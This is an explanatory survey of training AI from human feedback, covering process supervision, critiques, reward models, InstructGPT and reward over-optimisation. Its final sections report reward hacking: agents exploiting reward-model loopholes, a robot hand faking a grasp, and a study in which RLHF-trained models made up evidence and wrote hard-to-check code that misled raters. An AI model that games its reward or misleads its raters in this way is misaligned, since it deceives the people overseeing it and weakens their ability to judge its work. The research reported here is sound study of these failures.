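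*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, 2025) reports that guiding people in how to demonstrate skills improved robot learning by 89% on the skill they practised and by 70% on skills they had not practised.

A correction takes less work than a full demonstration because the person changes only the part that went wrong, for instance by briefly taking over a robot's controls. It shows the agent both where the mistake was and what to do instead. But the person has to know a better action and can correct only the mistakes they see.

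### Judging every step of an argument

For a language model solving a maths problem, people can judge the final answer (*outcome supervision*) or each line of reasoning (*process supervision*). Outcome supervision needs no people if there is an answer key. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution.

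Early in the project, the researchers had also let people correct the model. If every suggested next step was bad, the person could write their own and let the model continue. The researchers dropped this because the solutions often dragged on through reasonable but useless steps or needed constant correction.

A reward model trained on the labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Three steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10 score about 0.09, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. The reward model picked the highest-scoring of many solutions written by a fixed language model, and 78.2% of its picks were right on a sample of the MATH benchmark. On 234 questions from recent exams, 72.9% were right, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

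The advantage makes sense because locating a mistake conveys more information than marking a solution wrong. If 90% of the model's attempts at a hard problem fail, the label "wrong" conveys only about 0.15 bits. Pointing to the first mistake among ten equally likely steps adds another 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues also argue that where no answer key exists, this detail takes little extra work to provide, because a person checking a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway.

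The headline comparison is hard to interpret because the two reward models had learned from very different sets of solutions. In a fairer test on smaller models, with identical solutions and the large reward model replacing human raters, process supervision still did better at every amount of data. An earlier study of primary-school maths had found the two methods about equally accurate. Lightman and colleagues also never used their reward model for reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether its scores would stay reliable when a policy was trained to maximise them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step judges are risky as the main reward because policies can exploit their flaws.

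Later work has mostly stopped asking people to label steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes several replacements, including automatically constructed labels, estimates of an action's value based on the outcome of the attempt, and step judges trained with formal verification tools. The paper's own method uses a program to check whether each step has the correct input and output types.

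Another option is to have a model do the labelling and have people only audit the result. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for systems that search for documents before answering a question. The research team checked 50 attempts by hand, which is very little work compared with producing 800,000 labels. However, they agreed with only 84% of the model's step labels.

### Written comments

A written comment can point out an error and suggest a remedy, and it takes less work to write than a complete solution. But it is difficult to get a model to learn from it. A chatbot trained to revise its answers after seeing critiques may get better only at following critiques, when users want a good answer the first time.

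Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two solutions. In *self-distillation*, the model answers, reads a critique and revises. Training then makes the revised answer more likely in response to the original question, with no critique in view. The strength of the update depends on how much better the revision is than a typical first attempt:

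$$A_i = R(\text{revision}_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(\text{first attempt}_j)$$

Suppose a quarter of first attempts are right and critiques fix all the rest. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts from each revision's reward gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The more usual method, comparing revisions with one another, would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from perfect corrections.

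In *feedback modelling*, the model also learns to predict the critique. It can therefore learn even when every attempt fails, and it can later criticise its own drafts.

The table shows accuracy on first attempts, except for the story-writing test, LitBench, which a language model graded from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
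| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were much larger on puzzles than on maths. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered.

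Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter learner, generated all of these critiques, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred from the larger model. Critiques written by people could be better or worse, and they would certainly cost more.

### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can also help by supplying background knowledge that people would otherwise have to convey one comparison at a time. *ICPL* (in-context preference learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write six reward functions in code, from a task description and the simulator's code. One agent trained on each function, and a person watched videos of the results and picked the best and the worst. GPT-4 then received the code behind those two and wrote six new versions.

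Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds of these nine comparisons make 45, and choosing among the five winners adds four more, for 49 in total. With simulated raters, ICPL scored 12.0 on a task with a four-legged walker, while the best conventional method scored 8.5 after 15,000 comparisons.

Much of this came from GPT-4's prior knowledge. Without feedback, it wrote a reward that scored 9.4 on the same task. Feedback from real volunteers raised that to 11.1, but made almost no difference on a task with a humanoid robot (8.4 against 8.3). All these figures are the best of five runs. ICPL also can't help when a video doesn't show whether the task succeeded, as with a robot dog following commands that the viewer can't see.

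The clearest case for human judgement was teaching a humanoid to "jump like a real human", which is hard to define in code. In the first round, a volunteer chose a robot that pushed with both legs but never left the floor over robots that got off the ground by lifting one leg. Later versions bent both legs and jumped. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final result to the best jump that GPT-4 had produced without feedback.

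Encouraging promising behaviour had left Ibarz and colleagues' agents stuck. It probably worked here because the language model used the choice as a hint for its next draft rather than as the definition of a good jump. In each round, the volunteers waited several hours while new agents trained, so ICPL saves a great deal of labour but little time.

### Matching the feedback to the task

None of these studies compared all the forms of feedback on the same task, so the matches below are partly a matter of judgement.

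| Feature of the task | What to ask for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People can recognise a good result but not produce one | Comparisons | Little information per hour; both options may be bad |
| The agent almost never succeeds by chance | A few demonstrations, then comparisons | The agent copies the demonstrator's weaknesses |
| A trainer can watch simple behaviour live | Approval and disapproval, with a separate signal for guidance | Praise fades as behaviour becomes routine |
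| The agent is nearly right and the person knows the fix | Corrections | Constant rescuing if the agent is still weak |
| One mistake ruins a long chain of reasoning | Audits of step labels made by programs or models | The policy exploits errors in a learned judge |
| The model can improve its answer once it knows what is wrong | Written comments | The large gains came from a model's critiques, not people's |
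| A simulator is available and videos show success | The best and worst of several videos, with a language model rewriting the reward | Hours of retraining between rounds |

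## Training a reward model from people's comparisons

Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, but a reward model can learn from a few thousand of them to predict which of two clips people will prefer. It learns to give higher scores to the behaviour people preferred, then scores millions of steps that nobody watches.

### Three processes running at once

The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run in parallel:

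1. The policy acts in a game or simulator. The reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. The system cuts short clips from this behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy starts using the updated version.

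In the Atari runs, the policy trained for 50 million steps, and the reward model scored every step. People made 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the total.

An untrained reward model gives meaningless scores, and a policy that learns from them may pick up behavior that later training never corrects. The Atari runs therefore began with 500 comparisons of clips from random play, and the reward model trained on these before the policy started learning.

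### The Bradley–Terry model

People say which clip is better, but the policy needs a number for every step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the reward model's scores for two clips, each added up over all the steps in the clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

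If the clips score 2 and 1, the chance that the person prefers the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Elo ratings work the same way, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat{P}[1 \succ 2] + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}[2 \succ 1] \right)$$

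Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, and the reverse if they chose clip 2. Both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip, as predicted, and 1.31 if they pick the second. The unexpected choice also changes the scores more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between them has a size of 0.73 instead of 0.27. A tie moves the two scores closer together.

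A single comparison doesn't show which of a clip's 25 steps made it better. But over thousands of comparisons, the moments just before a missed ball in Pong appear mostly in clips that people rejected, so the reward model learns to give those moments low scores. Programs that learn from the results of whole games use the same averaging to learn which moves were good.

The formula is a simplification. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the formula "deliberately minimal" and treats it as a local approximation that is useful because it leads to a simple loss. The formula is still the basis of the most common way to train reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

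### Careless answers and three reward models

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. If the reward model scores that clip 10 points above the other, the plain formula gives the opposite answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip adds 10 to the loss. Training would then distort the scores to reduce that loss.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the prediction becomes

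$$\hat{P}' = 0.9\,\hat{P} + 0.05$$

The 73% in the example falls to 71%, and every prediction stays between 5% and 95%. A person's mistake on an obvious pair now adds at most 3 to the loss.

The system also trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. The samples were drawn with replacement, so a comparison could appear several times in a sample or not at all. The system rescaled the models' scores to a common range and averaged them, which reduces the effect of any one model's errors. It also used disagreement among the models to help choose which clips to show people.

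The researchers tested whether comparisons were the right thing to learn from by training the reward model on each clip's exact total score instead. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

### Results on robots and Atari games

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent. This let them measure how much of the original reward the agent earned. They also had to remove indirect clues, so they blanked out the score on the Atari screen and let episodes continue after a robot fell over, because the agent could have learned from the ending alone that falling is bad.

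Following short instructions, the contractors played each Atari game for five minutes and then picked the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what they could see. The original robot tasks also penalised too much force at the joints, but the researchers dropped that penalty because force isn't visible in a video.

Agents trained with 700 human labels performed nearly as well on all eight robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Depending on the task, a human label was anywhere from half as useful to just as useful as an error-free computer-generated one.

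Results on the seven Atari games were mixed. With 3,300 computer-generated labels, agents did almost as well in BeamRider and Pong as agents trained on the game's own score, but in Breakout and Space Invaders agents trained on such labels never matched them. With 5,500 human labels, agents learned something useful in most games but failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Later experiments by Ibarz and colleagues fit that explanation. Their reward model didn't learn from human labels to distinguish between covering one tile and covering two within a short clip, but its scores matched the game's well over 1,000 steps.

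The method is most useful for goals that have no reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars instead of overtaking them.

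Each benchmark result with human labels comes from a single run, while the results with computer-generated labels come from five runs per robot task and three per game, so a small difference between the two could be chance. One of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks, and the researchers also provided the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours. Those behaviours had no true reward to measure, so the evidence of success is what the videos show.

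### When people's judgements beat the original reward

Human labels did better than the alternatives on two tasks. On one of them, agents controlling Ant, a four-legged robot, learned more from human labels than from computer-generated labels based on the true reward. The researchers had told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less.

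In Enduro, players score by overtaking cars. An agent pressing buttons at random rarely manages this, so it has little to learn from. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and an agent trained on their judgements beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. Another algorithm, DQN, reached about the same level from the score alone, so the raters' judgements made up for the first algorithm's weakness at exploring.

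Adding rewards for progress towards a goal is called *reward shaping*. Some of it happens without human insight. The robots trained with 1,400 computer-generated labels did slightly better than those trained with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success.

People may add more shaping because of how they judge clips. Suppose a robot is five steps from its charger and loses 1 point for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the charger, and in another, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so people judging by total reward would be split evenly, but most people would choose the first.

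In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain such choices through *regret*, the future reward that a clip's decisions lose compared with the best possible ones. The robot that walks towards the charger has a regret of 0. The other wastes two steps and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4. Putting these numbers into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the totals gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret described real people's choices better than total reward did.

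If people judge by regret, a reward model trained in the usual way learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage* rather than the task's reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action, so the agent can find the best action from the immediate score, without working out what will happen later. Knox and colleagues argue that this is why the method works so well in practice even though its assumption about people is wrong.

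Errors in the approximate scores can also make the total for a loop of actions positive, and the agent can then earn more by repeating the loop than by finishing the task. The robot whose trainer praised every step towards a door had the same incentive to walk back and forth.

Human shaping was less successful in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, where human labels beat computer-generated ones only in Beamrider. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the games where human labels did worse, part of the problem was that people penalised dying, while the game's score did not. Penalising death lowers the benchmark result, but it isn't an error if the agent is meant to keep the character alive, a goal the score leaves out.

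Human judgement can therefore give an agent a reward that is easier to learn from than the original, but it doesn't reliably improve on a reward function that is already good.

### PEBBLE: getting more from each label

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy learning algorithms, which work well with a reward model that keeps changing but need a lot of experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores old experience and learns from it many times.

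When an agent reuses old experience, the stored rewards may be out of date. Suppose a reward model trained on only a few comparisons gave a robot's early stumble a score of 0.4, but after more comparisons would give it −0.3. If the old score stays in storage, the agent learns from a mixture of outdated and current scores. PEBBLE rescores all stored experience every time the reward model changes, which takes computing time but no human time. A new label can therefore change what the agent learns from all its stored experience, including behaviour from long before anyone gave that label.

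PEBBLE also saves labels at the start of training. A new agent mostly twitches or falls over, and a person who compares two clips of twitching can teach it very little. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps without any labels, using a reward for doing something new:

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \left\| s - s_{(k)} \right\|$$

Here, s is the robot's current situation, described by numbers such as the positions and speeds of its joints, and s₍ₖ₎ is the kth most similar situation it has been in. The reward is high when the robot's situation is unlike any it has been in before, so it learns to produce varied movements that are worth comparing.

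With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. Christiano and colleagues' raters took about four seconds per comparison, and at that rate 1,400 would take a person about an hour and a half. Lee and colleagues also updated the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO. Even with 2,100 labels, the updated method didn't match PPO trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, rescoring improved results significantly, and exploring first improved them further.

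Robot-arm tasks required far more labels. PEBBLE matched SAC on six of them, such as opening a door or pressing a button, using 2,500 to 50,000 labels per task. At four seconds per label, that would take a person about three to 55 hours per task.

All of these figures are averages over ten runs with a scripted teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward. The researchers also acted as teachers, for at most an hour per task. They taught the one-legged robot to backflip with 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues used 900. Neither paper reports a score for the quality of the flips, so the reduction may be smaller than it looks. In another test, a simulated walker had earned the maximum score on the original reward by walking on one leg, and 200 human comparisons trained it to use both.

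### Mistakes by the teacher

The scripted teacher never makes a mistake. A follow-up benchmark, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), simulated teachers with human weaknesses. Some gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, some paid more attention to the end of a clip, and others skipped pairs in which neither clip showed anything useful. PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method both did well with correct labels, but often did poorly with the teacher that was wrong 10% of the time. Skipping pairs or declaring ties did no such harm, and on the four-legged robot it worked better than always choosing a winner, so raters should have a way to say when they aren't sure.

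Later methods try to repair these weaknesses. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several, including RIME, which filters out labels that look wrong, and QPA, which has people compare behaviour close to the current policy's. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some newer methods perform well with up to 30% wrong labels. But those tests flip labels at random, and real people are more likely to misjudge some kinds of clip than others.

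Few of these methods have been tested with real raters. In one exception, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 labels to teach a simulated robot arm to open a window. PEBBLE did poorly, while a method that started from a rough hand-written reward and used the labels to correct it learned faster and succeeded more often. The small number of labels put PEBBLE at a disadvantage, since its smallest previous budget for the same task was 2,500. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward on the screen as a guide, so their answers did not depend only on their own judgement.

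### Summaries of Reddit posts

The same formula applies to language models, which write text instead of moving a robot. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a language model trained to imitate the summaries people wrote for their own posts. Raters then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, and a copy of the language model learned to predict their choices. This copy, the reward model, outputs a single number for a whole summary instead of the next word.

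The policy then wrote a million summaries during training and tried to maximise

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the post, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes summaries that the starting model would have been very unlikely to write. It keeps the policy close to text that the reward model was trained to score, because optimizing too far against a reward model's score eventually makes the summaries worse. For the largest model, the logarithm averaged 14 and β was 0.05, so the penalty was about 0.7. To offset that penalty, a summary needs a score 0.7 higher, which corresponds to a 67% chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley–Terry formula.

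A million summaries from about 65,000 comparisons is about 15 summaries per comparison, far fewer than the roughly 9,000 steps per comparison in the Atari runs. Even so, labeling didn't have to keep pace with training, because the researchers collected comparisons in large batches, added each batch to the earlier ones, and used the same data to train several reward models and policies.

Getting good labels took a lot of work. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. The rating took thousands of hours, or at least roughly two minutes per comparison.

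Raters still agreed with one another only 72% of the time. On one set of comparisons, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and people made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each person was wrong about 16% of the time, more than the 10% that caused trouble in B-Pref. But the simulated teacher in B-Pref was just as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair as about a close one, while people probably disagree mostly about close pairs, where a wrong answer does less damage. When the researchers discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, so much of their disagreement came from things that one person had missed.

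Taking the majority answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually paid for one label per pair so it could cover more pairs. Discarding answers that raters had marked as uncertain did not improve the reward model, and neither did leaving out the raters who agreed least with others.

The largest version of the reward model predicted a rater's choices nearly as well as another rater did. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher in 97% of cases. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the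 time.

Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels gained a little over three points. Doubling the size of the reward model gained 1.8 points and required no extra human work.

Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The policy's longer summaries accounted for about a third of the gap between the two training methods at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

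The learned reward also agreed with raters much better than ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but no more often than chance on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback.

This result doesn't show that comparing summaries is the best use of raters' time, because they could have spent the same thousands of hours writing excellent summaries for the model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues said they couldn't afford to test this alternative.

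### InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to almost anything a user might ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how about 40 contractors helped to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The project used three sets of prompts:

| Stage of training | Prompts | What people provided |
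|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 13,000 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Training the reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

Ranking several answers makes better use of the time a rater spends reading a prompt, since four ranked answers yield six pairwise comparisons and nine yield 36. These comparisons overlap because each answer appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. Processing all the comparisons from each prompt together solved the problem and required less computation.

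The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned standards the raters shared, rather than individual tastes. But all the raters had been selected and instructed in the same way, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the reward would suit the public. Even an answer that most raters like can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a rater who rewards a confident tone in an incorrect answer.

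Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. When answering from a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

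The comparison with GPT-3 overstates the reward model's effect, because InstructGPT had also learned from 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. A fairer test compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only from those answers, and InstructGPT won 73% of the time. Human comparisons and reinforcement learning therefore produced a large improvement over imitation alone.

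Most of the judges in these tests had also supplied the preferences used to train the model, which could have biased the results in its favour. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with raters who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did.

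## Detecting when an agent exploits its reward model or its raters

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scored all of InstructGPT's answers, with no person judging them. This works as long as the answers resemble those that people compared beforehand, but training changes the answers. If the longer answer was usually the better one in those comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good, which is mostly true for answers of ordinary length. A policy trained on its scores then writes longer and longer answers, well beyond any that people compared, and the score keeps rising even after the extra words start to make the answers worse.

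This is *over-optimisation*, and it limits how long training can run without human input. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions that policies at OpenAI had this problem and wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

People's comparisons only partly determine how a reward model scores unfamiliar answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, changing only the random seeds. The largest models were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs of Reddit summaries, at 71%. But when one model picked the best of many summaries, models whose seeds had differed from the start of training scored its picks clearly lower than it did. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement.

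### The scaling law for over-optimisation

Tracking the decline with human raters would take a huge number of labels, because the raters would have to measure small differences at many points in training. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing.

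To measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point, the researchers used the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the starting policy gave a certain answer one time in 100 and the new policy always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries contains the same logarithm.

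With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward in reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into them. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
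| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

The peak is where the slope, a − b − b log d, is zero, which gives log d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5. At d = 12.2 the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse.

The true reward lags the reward model's score and eventually falls, for two reasons according to Gao and colleagues. A policy that searches for high scores also finds answers that the reward model overrates, so part of any high score is luck. If the model's errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of an apparent gain is real. Random error makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one, but it wouldn't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained.

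Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed. Cutting b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the researchers found no equally simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times didn't.

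Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that a more capable policy doesn't exploit the reward model sooner, but I wouldn't rely on a comparison of only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) presents this result alongside evidence from other tasks, in which more capable agents often got a higher score and a lower true reward than weaker ones.

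### Later tests of the law

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall in true reward with openly available models. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among real raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements serve as the true measure.

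The formula for label count came in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. This is discouraging for anyone buying labels, since doubling M adds only 0.69 to log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises the square root of log M by about 40%.

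The measurements fit this law well for reward models of three sizes, with labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted about as well as growth proportional to its square root, but growth proportional to M fitted badly everywhere. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the law still needs testing with human labels and with a policy that reinforcement learning has changed.

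Collecting new labels as the policy changes helps, but it works much better if a team catches the problem early. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports simulations in which policies trained on a single round of labels became worse than their starting point once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies stayed better than their starting point, although the gains levelled off after the third and some over-optimisation remained. Each round restarted training from the original starting point. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with an updated reward model.

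### Training against a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues saw the reward model's score diverge from the actual game score in their Atari experiments. They froze reward models from their most successful runs, each trained on the full set of 6,800 labels, and used them to train new agents from scratch with no further human feedback.

New agents trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained with one that was still learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the agents exploited loopholes in the reward model, and the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed. A likely reason is that the new agents took different paths from the original agents and reached situations that the labels had never covered.

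When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained mistakes. These drops were temporary because once an agent used a loophole often, it showed up in the clips, and new labels marked it as bad. Most of these runs used simulated raters with access to the true score, so the raters never favoured behaviour merely because it looked good.

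### When training misleads the raters

Gao and colleagues point out that a gold reward model can't show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want. They cite a robot hand from OpenAI's early work that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether language models learn to mislead human raters. In one task, 35 raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. They ran the story task with two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on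 general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students tended to check code.

After training, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The raters also made more mistakes:

| Task | Raters' errors before → after | Wrong answers approved before → after |
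|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The trained story models made up more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. After training, wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's own tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but the rater accepted only the trained model's. The student raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. With so few students, the programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

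Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), when the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. Neither the language model nor the reward model could tell a true answer from a false one, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

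Chandna and colleagues then gave both networks the whole story, using a newer language model that could fit it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup, and they saw no reward hacking. Returning to the shortened stories stopped most of the learning but did not cause hacking, so truncation alone doesn't explain the original result. They tried only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information by design, because real raters also judge without seeing everything.

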